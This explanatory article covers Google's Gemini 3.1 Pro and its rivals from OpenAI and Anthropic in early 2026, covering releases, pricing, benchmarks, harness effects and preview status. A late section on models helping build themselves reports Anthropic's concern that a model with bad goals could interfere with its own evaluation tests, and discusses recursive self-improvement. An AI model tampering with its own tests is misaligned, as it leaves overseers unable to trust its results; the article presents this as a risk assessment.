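# Gemini 3.1 Pro and the competition among leading AI models in early 2026

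## Background: the companies, the tests and the winter of 2025–26

Gemini 3.1 Pro is a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text (and in this case also images, audio and video) to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on a computer. Google released it on 19 February 2026, three months after its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, and two weeks after Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a new model. All of these were frontier models, meaning they were among the most capable general AI models available at the time.

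Much of the commentary on the release was about whether Google now led the field. Leading could mean having the best scores on published tests, being preferred by users, or succeeding commercially, which for Google included the share price of its parent company Alphabet, an agreement with Apple and what customers paid. A company can be well ahead on one of these measures and behind on another. In the winter of 2025–26, a lead in test scores could also pass to a rival in less than a month.

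### The three companies

Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014 for roughly $500 million, as Goldman recounted in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (2025). In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its AI divisions, and put Hassabis in charge. Google sells subscriptions to the Gemini app and charges developers and companies for access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send requests to a model. It also builds Gemini into products that people already use, above all Search.

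OpenAI makes ChatGPT, which set off the current AI boom when it was released on 30 November 2022. The company sells ChatGPT subscriptions to individuals and firms, and API access to the underlying GPT models. It also offers Codex, a programming tool. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by December 2025, according to *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025).

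Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Customers use Claude through free and paid plans, a programming tool called Claude Code, an API and the major cloud platforms, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6*. Anthropic is strongest among businesses. Kahn and colleagues cite an estimate by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic had 40% of the enterprise market in late 2025, OpenAI 27% and Gemini 21%. The exact shares may be unreliable, because Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and OpenAI disputes the figures.

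### What a model reads and what it costs

Models read and write text in tokens. A short common word is usually one token, and a long or rare word may be several. Companies set API prices by the token and charge more for output than for input. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, cost $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025). A developer who sent it a 100,000-token document and got back a 10,000-token analysis would have paid 17.5 cents for the input and 14 cents for the output.

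A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts up to 1,048,576 tokens of input and can write up to 65,536 in reply, according to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*. Anthropic says its own window of about a million tokens can hold an entire codebase or dozens of research papers. But its Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 200,000 tokens by default and a million only in a beta version at a higher price, according to Willison's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026).

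Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers. GPT-5.2 has five levels, from "none" to "xhigh". At higher levels, the model usually writes more intermediate tokens, which takes longer and costs more, but it tends to score better on hard problems. OpenAI ran nearly all of its published tests of GPT-5.2 at the maximum level, so a customer who picks a low setting pays less but probably gets weaker results than the published ones. Google sells its slowest and costliest form of reasoning separately, as a mode called Deep Think.

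An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. In one of OpenAI's examples, a traveller's flight from Paris is delayed and they miss a connection to Austin. They need a night in New York and, for medical reasons, a special seat. A plain chatbot could advise the traveller what to ask the airline, while an agent with access to the booking system can rebook the flight, assign the seat and arrange compensation, using the result of each step in the next.

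### How people compare models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In OSWorld, for instance, a model attempts hundreds of tasks in real programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice by clicking and typing on a simulated computer. Its score is the share of tasks it completes.

A model's benchmark score also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and memory. Changing the harness can change the score substantially. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, OpenAI reported 34.5% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with no tools and 45.5% when the same model could search the web and run Python code. Smaller changes can matter too. For a test of customer service in telecoms, OpenAI added a short, generally helpful instruction to the prompt to improve performance, and disclosed this. When two companies publish scores on the same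 benchmark using different harnesses, part of the difference may come from the harnesses.

A verified score removes some of this doubt because the organisation behind the benchmark measures it, using unpublished tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation does this for ARC-AGI-2, a test made up of abstract puzzles, and Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* cites the foundation's verification for its result. In the name of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, "Verified" means that people have checked the tasks for soundness, and companies that report scores on it have often run the test themselves. On the ARC Prize leaderboard, "preview" marks an unofficial entry that may rest on incomplete testing, as TechInformed pointed out, whereas Google uses the word for a model that the public can already use but is not yet generally available.

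Other rankings have no answer key at all. On LMArena, a public website, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the reply they prefer. The site turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the gap is a model's rating minus its opponent's, then

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

The formula gives the higher-rated model a 51.4% chance of winning with a lead of 10 points, 57% with 50, 64% with 100, 76% with 200 and 91% with 400. If the ratings are equal, each model's chance is 50%. Every 100 points multiply the odds of winning by about 1.8, and every 400 points multiply them by ten. A model can therefore lead the table by a few points and still lose almost half of its contests with the runner-up.

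Ratings are meaningful only when compared with others from the same set of contests. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro, it announced a rating of 1501 on LMArena and 1487 on WebDev Arena, a separate ranking for web programming. The two rankings had different opponents and votes, so the lower rating does not mean the model was worse at web programming. Voters also choose the answers they like, which are not always the correct ones.

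### Gemini 3 and the "code red"

Google had been on the defensive for three years. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, but OpenAI was the first to turn such a model into a mass-market product. Google responded by declaring a "code red". The first Gemini models, released in December 2023, did not end its difficulties. In early 2024 Gemini's image generator produced pictures of black Vikings and black Nazis, and later that year Google's AI summaries in Search included advice to eat glue and rocks.

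Google's recovery began before Gemini 3. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) reports that its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had held first place on LMArena for more than six months. OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August 2025 to mixed reactions, and Fortune (2025) traced investors' doubts about the company to that month.

Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in preview on 18 November 2025. The same day it put the model into the Gemini app, its services for developers and businesses, and AI Mode, the conversational part of Search. Google had never brought a new Gemini model to Search on its release day. It held back the Deep Think mode for further safety testing.

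Gemini 3 was well received. On launch day Albergotti, in *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3* (2025), reported that the model beat OpenAI's best on several key benchmarks, and added that AI companies regularly leapfrog one another. Kahn and colleagues reported that influential users quickly praised its answers to business questions, its writing and its code. Specialists were struck that Google attributed part of the gain to pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict the next word across enormous quantities of data. Many in the industry had thought that this stage could yield little further improvement. According to rumours that OpenAI did not confirm, several of its large pre-training runs in 2025 had produced no improvement.

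Usage figures from those weeks are weaker evidence of the model's effect. News reports on Gemini 3 often mentioned that the Gemini app had reached 650 million monthly users, up from 450 million in July, but Alphabet had announced that figure before the launch, with its third-quarter results. Preliminary data from the analytics firm SimilarWeb, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, show that visits to Gemini's website rose by 14.3% to 1.35 billion in November, while visits to ChatGPT's slipped to 5.84 billion. Gemini 3 Pro was available for only the last 13 days of that month, and for most of those days Nano Banana Pro, a popular new image generator that Google had built on it, was also attracting attention.

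OpenAI still took the threat seriously. On Monday 1 December, its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, writing, "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT." The Information and The Wall Street Journal broke the story. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), citing its own sources, reported that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. He wanted faster, more reliable and more personal responses, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025), and he postponed work on advertising and other projects to get them.

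Ten days later Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told reporters that a code red was a way to concentrate resources on one area and decide what could wait, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (2025). The company planned for this one to last eight weeks and end in late January with a second large product update. OpenAI had called code reds before, over the Chinese company DeepSeek and over Anthropic's Claude, so the term suggests a management routine as much as an emergency. Altman soon told CNBC that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT's figures less than he had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. He gave no numbers and had an obvious interest in playing down the damage.

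OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Accounts differ on whether it was a response to Gemini 3. Simo said it was not, because OpenAI had worked on the model for many months. She said the code red had helped with the release but did not explain why it came that week. Selected customers had already been testing the model for several weeks, which would mean that OpenAI had finished it before Altman sent his memo. The Verge, citing people familiar with the company's plans, reported that GPT-5.2 was OpenAI's first response to Gemini 3 and that the company had originally planned to launch it later in December. This account appears in Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*.

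The two accounts differ over the launch date but are otherwise closer than they seem. A frontier model takes longer than three weeks to build, and The Verge's sources did not suggest that OpenAI had built one that quickly. Goldman reported that Altman's memo of 1 December already promised a new reasoning model for the following week, one that beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests. So if competition did bring the launch forward, OpenAI had made that decision by the time the code red began.

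Kahn and colleagues judged that GPT-5.2 had put OpenAI back on top of many closely watched benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro had led OpenAI on those tests for 23 days.

### Releases up to 19 February 2026

Releases did not slow after the new year, and the table below lists the main ones from the three companies. Most of Google's dates come from its log of changes to the Gemini API. OpenAI's *Changelog* records when each OpenAI model reached developers, which was sometimes weeks after the announcement. The Deep Think update is dated 12 February, the day Payne reported it in *Google’s new Gemini 3 Deep Think update* (2026). Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, the announcement of 19 February, also places it in the previous week. Epoch AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* and Willison, who wrote about the model on the day it came out, both date the release of Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 17 February.

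| Date | Company | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1, in the API |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro, in preview |
| 20 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro), in preview |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 |
| 17 December 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Flash, a faster and cheaper model, in preview |
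| 18 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2-Codex, for programming; in the API from 14 January 2026 |
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex; in the API from 24 February |
| 12 February 2026 | Google | Update to Gemini 3 Deep Think |
| 17 February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| 19 February 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, in preview |

Five of these releases fell within the fifteen days that ended with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap between announcement and API access affects any comparison from that fortnight. OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex two weeks before Google's launch but did not make it available through its API until five days after that launch. Before that, outsiders comparing the two models had to run OpenAI's inside OpenAI's own products, in a harness that OpenAI had chosen.

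## What Google released on 19 February 2026

Google announced Gemini 3.1 Pro in a blog post on 19 February 2026 and began rolling it out the same day. Consumers could use it in the Gemini app, with higher usage limits for subscribers to the paid AI Pro and Ultra plans. Only those subscribers could use it in NotebookLM, a tool for working with one's own documents. Developers got access through the Gemini API and several programming tools, including Antigravity, Google's platform for building software with agents. Companies could use it in Gemini Enterprise and in Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for running AI models. The announcement did not mention AI Mode in Search, which had received Gemini 3 Pro on the day that model launched.

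The model accepts text, images, audio, video and PDF files but answers only in text. According to Google, one request can hold about 45 minutes of video with sound, or 8.4 hours of audio. The text output can be code, so the model can produce pictures and animations indirectly. Google's demonstrations included a live dashboard of the International Space Station's orbit and a simulated flock of starlings that users steer with their hands.

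Google released all of this as a preview. It said it wanted to validate the changes and make further progress on "ambitious agentic workflows" before making the model generally available, which it promised to do "soon". The label made little difference to ordinary users of the app but mattered more to companies, because Google can withdraw a preview at short notice. Vu_Thanh_Tung was told on Google's developer forum, in the thread *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, that the minimum notice was two weeks and that enterprises should consider stable models instead.

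### A ".1" built on Gemini 3 Pro

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the first ".1" release in the Gemini line, according to Constellation Research's *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). Google had previously marked its mid-generation models with a ".5", as in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The smaller step fits Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which lists Gemini 3 Pro as the new model's basis. Gemini 3 Pro was not a modification of any earlier model, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025).

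Both are sparse mixture-of-experts transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then transforms each token's numbers separately. The feed-forward parts usually hold most of the model's parameters, the values that training adjusts. In a mixture-of-experts model, many smaller networks called experts take the place of one large feed-forward network, and a token passes through them as follows:

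1. A small network called the router computes a score for each expert from the token's numbers.
2. The layer keeps the few experts with the highest scores and skips the others.
3. Each of the remaining experts processes the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores.
4. The result moves on to later layers, which have routers and experts of their own.

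If x is the token's list of numbers, Eᵢ(x) the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) its weight, then

output = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the selected experts only.

SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Gemini 3.1 Pro model for advanced reasoning tasks* (2026) describes the model as activating only some of its parameters when it generates a response. The model selects experts again for every token, so a long answer may use most of them. Google has not published how many experts the model has or uses per token, but if a layer had 64 experts of equal size and used two per token, each token would need only 1/32 of the layer's expert parameters. The layer would have the capacity of 64 experts but do the arithmetic of only two for each token. The computers running it would still need enough memory for all 64.

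Google disclosed little else. In the new card, the entries on architecture, training data, hardware, software and known limitations all refer to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. In that card, Google DeepMind lists public web documents, licensed material, data from users of Google's products, and synthetic data generated by AI models as training data. Google trained Gemini 3 Pro on its own chips, called TPUs. It also used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, on material that included multi-step problems and mathematical proofs. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture details and training methods as undisclosed. Google also did not publish how much data or computing power it used for training.

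The largest omission from the model cards is what Google changed between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which more than doubled its predecessor's score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, to 77.1%. The training data for both models ends in January 2025. This is consistent with Google keeping the result of its expensive pre-training and improving the later stages, but doesn't prove it. DeepLearning.AI reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro used roughly as many tokens as Gemini 3 Pro on ten benchmarks run by the firm Artificial Analysis and scored much higher. The gain there probably did not come from longer reasoning.

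### Deep Think and the thinking levels

Google had already used the new model a week earlier, in its update to Deep Think. It described Gemini 3.1 Pro as the "upgraded core intelligence" behind that update. Deep Think is therefore a setting that applies more computation when answering a problem, rather than a separate, larger model, and from February it ran on the same core as 3.1 Pro. Google kept the name Gemini 3 Deep Think, which makes results hard to compare because those from November 2025 and late February 2026 come from different underlying models.

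Deep Think's extra computation is expensive. DeepLearning.AI reports that Deep Think scores about 85% on ARC-AGI-2 at $13.62 per task, about fourteen times the cost of the standard model, which scores 77% at $0.96. In Google DeepMind's cybersecurity tests, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it after accounting for the cost of running it.

Developers who use the standard model have a cheaper control, the thinking level, which is Google's name for reasoning effort. It can be low, medium or high. High is the default, and medium was new with 3.1 Pro. Google charges for the tokens the model writes while reasoning at the same rate as the answer, so if a model reasons for 20,000 tokens and then writes a 10,000-token report, the customer pays for 30,000 tokens of output.

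### What it cost

Google kept the API prices of Gemini 3 Pro. They depend on the length of the input, as DeepLearning.AI's table sets out:

| Price per million tokens | Input up to 200,000 tokens | Input above 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| Input reused from a cache | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Output, including reasoning | $12.00 | $18.00 |

A request with 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens costs $0.32 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, of which $0.20 is for input and $0.12 is for output. The same request costs $0.315 on GPT-5.2 and $0.75 on Claude Opus 4.6, which charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

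The higher rates apply to the whole request, and not only to the tokens beyond the first 200,000. This produces a jump at the threshold. With 10,000 tokens of output each time, the totals are:

| Input tokens | Input cost | Output cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $0.20 | $0.12 | $0.32 |
| 200,000 | $0.40 | $0.12 | $0.52 |
| 200,001 | $0.80 | $0.18 | $0.98 |
| 300,000 | $1.20 | $0.18 | $1.38 |
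| 1,000,000 | $4.00 | $0.18 | $4.18 |

For a request with 10,000 tokens of output, going one token over the 200,000-token input threshold raises the bill by 46 cents. A customer with a 300,000-token document, about a thousand pages, could split it in half and pay $0.84 for two requests with 10,000 tokens of output each, instead of $1.38 for one. But then the model would never process the whole document at once, and being able to do so is the main reason to pay for a long context window.

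Caching saves more for anyone who asks several questions about the same document. Google stores the processed input for $4.50 per million tokens per hour, or $1.35 an hour for this document. Each reuse costs 12 cents instead of $1.20. Within a single hour, caching becomes cheaper from the third question.

List prices are only part of the cost, because some models use far more tokens than others for the same job. According to DeepLearning.AI, Artificial Analysis spent $892 running its ten benchmarks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and $2,304 on GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort, although the two models had similar list prices. Running the benchmarks on Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort cost $2,486.

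### Errors, quotas and a forced migration

Some developers had trouble with the model from the start. In the Google forum post *Gemini 3 Deprecated Before 3.1 Is Fully Rolled Out Across Devices*, tensedLad complained that Google had removed Gemini 3 from Antigravity before its successor had reached everyone. One proper working session used up the quota for the top models, leaving only the smaller Gemini Flash. On 23 February, Google added a second version of 3.1 Pro for agents that combine a command line with tools the developer has written. Google said this version was better at prioritizing those tools, which suggests that the original too often failed to use them.

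The complaints became more serious when Google withdrew the older model. It announced the retirement of Gemini 3 Pro on 26 February and shut it down eleven days later, on 9 March. A user in the forum thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* pointed out that this was less than the two weeks' notice Google promises for previews. Another user in the thread could not reach the 3.1 Pro API despite repeated attempts, and had never had that problem with 3 Pro. A third found the new model much worse at writing scenarios, especially humorous ones.

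ModelsLab's *Gemini 3 Pro Preview Deprecated March 9* reports "service unavailable" errors, waits of more than 30 seconds for the first token, and reasoning that looped, using up tokens without producing an answer. ModelsLab sells access to competing models, so it had a reason to stress the failures. Some of the faults were not new, since one developer who reported constant timeouts had also seen them with 3 Pro. These accounts show that some customers had difficulties, but they don't include a failure rate.

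### A preview until Gemini 4

Gemini 3.1 Pro seems never to have become generally available. On 19 May Google made a smaller model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, generally available, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, while 3.1 Pro stayed in preview. That month Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would follow in June. By 11 August it had still not appeared, and 凤凰网's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026) reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis thought Google might have shelved it.

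*Gemini 4 Argon is for cyber defenders only* (Tuffin, 2026) reports that at the end of September, 3.1 Pro was the only Pro model open to new API users and was still in preview after seven months. Its generally available predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was open only to customers who had used it before, and Google recommended Gemini 3.8 Flash for new projects.

Some developers were content with that, and one considered 3.8 Flash better than 3.1 Pro when set to high thinking. Tuffin reports that another relied on Gemini for millions of cases, each with up to several hundred thousand tokens of paperwork. That developer found the Flash models too weak for complicated rules, but could not use 3.1 Pro for work restricted to the United States because it was "bizarrely still not in General Availability status". Google's cloud documentation listed the model only under a "global" region, with no option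 to keep processing in one country.

Gemini 4 replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google unveiled the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (Geo News, 2026) presented it as an attempt to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Google opened Argon to developers, companies and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). AI Pro and Ultra subscribers got it in the Gemini app and AI Mode (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*). Gemini 3.1 Pro had been Google's newest Pro model for almost eight months, compared with three months for Gemini 3 Pro.

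A more capable model, Gemini 4 Carbon, became generally available on 10 November. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's log, lists Carbon's introductory price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The price doubled on 1 December, so the request that costs $0.32 on 3.1 Pro now costs $0.60 on Carbon. That day Google also began redirecting requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and announced that Carbon would replace Argon on 15 December.

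Google's log from 27 October to 3 December mentions neither a general release of Gemini 3.1 Pro nor a retirement date for it. *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）*, a Japanese list by oaoage updated on 29 November, includes shutdowns scheduled up to early February 2027, but none for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

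## The rival models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6

Gemini 3.1 Pro's main rivals were four models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in the ten weeks before it. Each company highlighted tests on which its own model did well, and these tests mostly differed from company to company.

| Model | Released | Price per million tokens (input / output) | A result its maker stressed |
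|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | $1.75 / $14 | Equalled or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons on office tasks (GDPval) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | $5 / $25 | Led GPT-5.2 by about 144 Elo points on office tasks (GDPval-AA) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | $1.75 / $14, from 24 February | Completed 77.3% of command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | $3 / $15 | Completed 72.5% of tasks on a simulated computer (OSWorld-Verified) |

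These results fit what the companies were selling. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.2 by saying that the average ChatGPT Enterprise user saves 40 to 60 minutes a day, and then gave the model's scores on office work. Businesses are Anthropic's strongest market, and ITPro's *Anthropic reveals Claude Opus 4.6, an enterprise-focused model* lists financial and legal tasks among the strengths the company highlighted. GPT-5.3-Codex runs inside a programming tool that does much of its work at a command line and has reached more than a million developers, according to an OpenAI figure quoted by Fast Company Middle East.

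The fit made the announcements a poor guide to which model was best overall. It doesn't prove that the companies chose tests to flatter their models, because they also train their models for the work that customers pay for, and a model may really be best at what its maker advertises.

### GPT-5.2

OpenAI sells GPT-5.2 in three versions. Instant is for quick everyday questions, Thinking reasons before it answers and suits longer work, and Pro reasons longest. In the API, Pro costs $21 per million input tokens and $168 per million output tokens, twelve times as much as Thinking. Thinking costs 40% more per token than GPT-5.1, but OpenAI said that on several agent tests Thinking reached a given quality for less money by using fewer tokens. The context window is 400,000 tokens, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 after “code red” Google threat alert*.

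OpenAI listed its GDPval results first. It built this benchmark from the work of 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Tasks include creating a sales presentation, an accounting spreadsheet or a schedule for an urgent care clinic. Human experts compare the model's version with a professional's and pick the better one or call it a tie. GPT-5.2 Thinking won 49.8% of the comparisons and tied 21.1%, for a combined 70.9%.

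OpenAI called GPT-5.2 Thinking its first model to perform at or above the level of human experts. That holds only for well-specified tasks, and in many jobs a large part of the difficulty is working out what to produce. The improvement also looks larger than the gain from one release to the next, because OpenAI compared the model with GPT-5, which scored 38.8% and came two releases earlier, and because GPT-5.2 had tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked.

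OpenAI said that answers containing errors were 30% less common with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-5.1, but that figure applies to tests with web search switched on, where the share of such answers fell from 8.8% to 6.1%. Without search, it fell only from 12.7% to 12.0%.

### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 as its top model, for long programming jobs and office work such as financial analysis. It costs the same as Opus 4.5. Its input price is almost three times that of GPT-5.2, and its output price is nearly twice as high.

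Developers using earlier Opus models had to set a fixed token budget for extra reasoning, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. Claude Opus 4.6 instead uses adaptive thinking, estimating how hard each request is and reasoning at length, briefly or not at all. It can also reason between tool calls. Developers can influence how much it reasons through four effort levels: low, medium, high (the default) and max. Anthropic warned that the extra reasoning can add cost and delay on simple tasks, and recommended medium effort for users who found the model overthinking.

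Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 shows that the model scored lower on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 when run at lower effort. It scored 65.4% at max effort, 61.1% at medium with 23% fewer output tokens, and 55.1% at low with 40% fewer. But on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, it scored higher at high effort (62.7%) than at max (59.5%).

Anthropic offered context compaction in beta for conversations and agent tasks that would outgrow the context window. When a conversation approaches a set length, 150,000 tokens by default, the model summarizes it, and the summary replaces the older messages. The model can then continue working, though it can lose details that the summary leaves out. OpenAI had offered developers a similar function with GPT-5.2.

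Anthropic also added agent teams to Claude Code as a research preview. A user can start several agents, which work in parallel and coordinate among themselves, and can take over any of them. Anthropic recommended teams for jobs that split into independent parts and involve a lot of reading, such as reviewing a codebase.

The context window grew from 200,000 tokens to a million, also in beta. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 scored 76% on a million-token version of the retrieval test MRCR v2, compared with 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test hides eight identical requests in a very long conversation, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that the model scored 3 points lower than Opus 4.5 on a test of reasoning over long texts. Anthropic's result is good evidence that Opus 4.6 can find a passage in a long document, but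 weaker evidence that it reasons well about the whole document.

For requests with more than 200,000 input tokens, Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $37.50 per million output tokens. A request with 300,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens cost about $3.38, compared with $1.38 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and $0.67 at GPT-5.2's list price.

Anthropic based its claim to lead in office work on GDPval-AA, a test that Artificial Analysis runs using 220 tasks from OpenAI's GDPval. Each model gets a command line and web access. Gemini 3 Pro then compares the models' work in pairs, without knowing which model produced what, and the results determine each model's Elo rating. Opus 4.6 scored about 144 points higher than GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort and 190 higher than Opus 4.5. By the Elo formula, Opus 4.6 should win about 70% of its comparisons with GPT-5.2.

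This is a clear lead, measured by an outside firm. But GDPval-AA compares models only with one another, so it can't show how often Opus 4.6 would match a professional, the kind of result OpenAI had claimed for GPT-5.2. It also relied on an AI judge, while OpenAI used human experts. Artificial Analysis has since changed the test and now uses a panel of judges, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so ratings from early 2026 are not comparable with current ones.

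### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day as Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) presents the model as combining GPT-5.2-Codex's programming skill with GPT-5.2's general knowledge, and as able to do nearly anything professionals do on a computer. The model reports on its progress as it works, and the user can ask questions or change its direction without making it start again. To test it on long jobs, OpenAI had it build two video games over millions of tokens, with follow-up prompts as vague as "fix the bug" and "improve the game".

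At launch, only customers with a paid ChatGPT plan could use GPT-5.3-Codex, through Codex. When OpenAI later opened API access, it charged the same as for GPT-5.2-Codex, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's latest GPT-5.3-Codex and audio models now on Microsoft Foundry*. OpenAI also said the model was 25% faster, which it attributed to better infrastructure and serving software. A week after the launch, it released a smaller version, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, that writes more than 1,000 tokens per second (OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026)).

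GPT-5.3-Codex's gains over previous models were uneven. It scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 64.0% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 64.7% on OSWorld-Verified, up from 38.2%. OpenAI also announced an industry high on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering in four programming languages, but the score rose only from 56.4% to 56.8%. The model matched GPT-5.2 on GDPval.

Anthropic announced the highest score on Terminal-Bench, 65.4% for Opus 4.6, but within a day OpenAI reported a score 12 points higher for GPT-5.3-Codex, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's new coding model GPT-5.3-Codex helped build itself* noted. Some of the gap may come from the harness. When Anthropic tested GPT-5.2-Codex, the model scored 57.5% in Terminus-2, the harness Anthropic used for Opus 4.6, and 64.7% in OpenAI's own Codex command-line tool. If OpenAI's tool raised GPT-5.3-Codex's score by a similar amount, that model's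 lead over Opus 4.6 would shrink to about five points. Opus 4.6 was ahead on computer use, with 72.7% on OSWorld-Verified.

### "Instrumental in creating itself"

The most widely discussed part of OpenAI's announcement was its claim that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". The Codex team had used early versions to debug the training, manage the deployment and diagnose test results.

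OpenAI gave several examples. Researchers used Codex to track patterns during training and to build applications that showed how the new model's behaviour differed from that of earlier models. Engineers used it to find bugs affecting users, and during the launch the model helped adjust computing capacity as traffic rose and fell. When one researcher wanted to know how much more work the model was doing per turn, the model wrote some simple text-matching rules, ran them over all the session logs and produced a report.

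Some headlines claimed that GPT-5.3-Codex had built itself. Landymore, in *OpenAI’s Latest AI Was Created Using “Itself,” Company Claims*, raised the question of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. Axon (2026), in the Ars Technica article *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code*, called "Codex built itself" an overstatement that OpenAI had not made. Axon pointed out that some other software companies were already using such tools to manage deployments, debug and handle test results.

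OpenAI's own tests support Axon's reading. The company's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines "High" capability in AI self-improvement as equivalent to a good mid-career research engineer, and rules out that the model had reached that level. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex on programming tasks from OpenAI's internal code, and slightly worse on 20 real problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day.

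So if GPT-5.3-Codex contributed more to its own development than earlier models had to theirs, this was probably not because it was a much better researcher. OpenAI's staff may have used it more widely, and its improved command-line skills may have helped. OpenAI said the model had greatly accelerated its teams' work but didn't give a figure.

Anthropic worked in much the same way, writing in its announcement of Opus 4.6 that "We build Claude with Claude." Its staff used the model extensively to debug the software for its own evaluation and to analyse the results under time pressure. Anthropic described this as a potential risk, since a model with bad goals could interfere with its own tests, and hurried staff might accept code they didn't fully understand. It did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6. None of the 16 employees it surveyed thought the model could fully automate an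 entry-level remote research or engineering job at the company.

### Claude Sonnet 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve days after Opus 4.6. It is cheaper than Opus 4.6 but has many of the same features, including adaptive thinking and compaction. It became the default model for users on the Free and Pro plans.

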